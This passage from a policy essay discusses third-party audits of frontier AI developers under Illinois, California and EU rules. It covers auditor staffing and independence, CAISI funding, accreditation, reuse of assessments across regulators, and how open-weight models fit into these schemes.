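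James and Chase Malackowski make a similar point, without opposing the law, in a July 2026 Korea Times column, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* They write that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". They expect the large accounting firms to hire technical staff easily but to struggle to fit frontier expertise into their audit methods. Evaluation groups have the expertise, but they test models and do not normally certify that a company has complied with a law. The Malackowskis founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain from the profession they call for.

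They also say that many evaluation groups have research relationships with developers and that the Act forbids this. That reading seems too strict. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a ban on financial interests, and an unpaid research project is not obviously a financial interest. METR's $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI would be harder to classify.

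The NYU centre had already answered the objection. It argued that auditors have until 2028 to prepare, that the law gives firms a reason to develop methods, and that the audit is modest because it checks a company against the company's own framework. The last reply is the most convincing, because an auditor does not need a theory of AI safety to find out whether a developer ran a test it had promised. The centre also suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, which would cost far less than creating a licensing system.

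The Malackowskis compare Illinois today to 19th-century Chicago, where grain grading and electrical testing grew into trusted institutions. But graders could inspect a load of grain, and laboratories could test whether a wire overheated. AI auditors can check records about as reliably, but they cannot assess a model's safety that reliably. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The new profession could therefore begin with compliance audits in 2028, but it is not ready to offer assurance beyond them.

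### How many people the work would take

Irwin describes a Massachusetts bill, still under negotiation in November 2026, that would require more: a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If an audit takes six people four months, an evaluation takes six people two months, and all six accord signatories are covered, the audits alone would need 12 full-time staff. Three evaluations a year for each company would bring the total to 30.

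Thirty people is a small number compared with the more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute alone. But METR could send only three investigators to OpenAI, one of them borrowed from Redwood Research. A specialist in biological weapons also cannot do the work of a specialist in cybersecurity. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer both technical questions and questions about how a company governs itself.

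Rules on independence shrink the pool further. Many experts own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own them if they disclose it. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An AI auditor whose clients all paid equal fees would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and the accord has only six signatories. Firms that also audit banks or software companies could meet that limit much more easily than a specialist.

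Legal risk may also keep auditors away. A small firm that could be sued for far more than its fee might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, while making sure someone is still liable for harm. They also suggest training graduate students and other academics as auditors, since they have many of the technical skills and could benefit from the income.

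Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill under which the government would do part of the assessment work until enough private assessors exist. For now, the government's capacity is small. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, reports that CAISI got $10 million of the $55 million that Congress gave NIST for AI work. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's total funding at about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan from another federal fund.

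IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts, and $100 million would pay for about 285. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a bill to make CAISI permanent would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI will need close to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it needed, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

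The Great American AI Act would authorise the $100 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money. The draft would let CAISI charge fees to assessors and large developers, and pay technical experts above the normal government scale, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Higher pay would help CAISI recruit, but it would be hiring from the same small pool as the private assessors it licensed.

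More staff would also do little for buyers if CAISI kept its results secret. In June 2026, the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

### Accrediting auditors and inspecting their work

Firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 can already seek accreditation (formal recognition of their competence) under rules written for AI. Frontier AI auditors have no equivalent, and California will register them without testing their competence.

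Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme. Candidates would first show basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor. This would let new staff learn on the job, which matters because the field needs them.

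Accreditation shows that a firm can do good work. Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style body to check whether the firm does. The body would be a non-profit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but its standards would need government approval. Several governments would appoint its board, and many members would come from outside AI and auditing, so that no single government or industry could control it.

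Specialists are scarce, and those repeating old audits cannot carry out new ones at the same time. A new body could begin by repeating one audit a year in full and publishing how closely the two teams agreed. It would then learn whether competent auditors reach the same conclusions, which it needs to know before it punishes anyone for reaching a different one.

### One assessment for several laws

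A developer that sells worldwide would like to pay for one assessment and send it to every regulator. Levi and colleagues advise companies to work out before 2028 how to combine their compliance programmes for Illinois, California and New York. The three states' laws cover the same companies, so one set of records could satisfy all three laws.

Regulators can share evidence more easily than conclusions. Suppose an outside laboratory tests whether a model helps with biological weapons. The developer could include the result in its report to the EU's AI Office, and its Illinois auditor could use it to confirm that the developer ran a test it had promised. But the AI Office could not rely on the auditor's report to decide whether the risk was acceptable, because the auditor would not have examined that question.

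The rules on independence also differ. Illinois lets the developer pay its auditor, while the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluators to be financially independent of the provider. A firm that depends on one developer's fees might therefore qualify in Illinois but not in the EU. A developer can avoid paying for two assessments by choosing an assessor that meets the strictest rule it faces and getting permission in the contract to share the full report.

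California's AB 1405 could make audits easier to reuse, because an auditor must state what it did not assess and where it lacked access. Another regulator could read those statements and ask only for the missing work. The auditor would still have to register in California, even if another state had already accepted its work.

### Small developers and open-weight models

Illinois requires audits only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although NetChoice warned that audits would hurt start-ups most. According to Cooley, a company that grows past the threshold has 90 days before the requirement applies. That leaves little time to find an auditor if the few good ones are busy.

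Small companies are more exposed to rules without a size threshold and to customers' demands. The Commission estimates a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system, which is 5% to 8% of revenue for a firm that brings in €500,000. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for small firms would leave gaps across the market. A small firm could save money by reusing test results for the model inside its product and paying only to test what it added.

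Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to fit into these schemes. A certificate tied to one version and its safety settings is of little use, because users can change both and the publisher cannot restore the safeguards or recall the copies. Before release, an assessor should therefore test the model with its safeguards removed and after further training, because some users will make both changes.

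Outsiders can also check an open-weight model more easily. They need no permission to download it, the publisher cannot secretly change the copy they are testing, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on an identical file. A government can test a foreign model whose publisher would never hire an American auditor. The budget request for CAISI includes money to evaluate Chinese models.

A company that builds a hiring tool on an open-weight model must still assess the tool under the AI Act, whatever the model's publisher has tested. If fifty firms each retrain the same model for hiring, Europe will need fifty assessments. These would take far fewer people if the publisher released its test questions and full results, because each firm could then repeat the tests and check what its retraining had changed.
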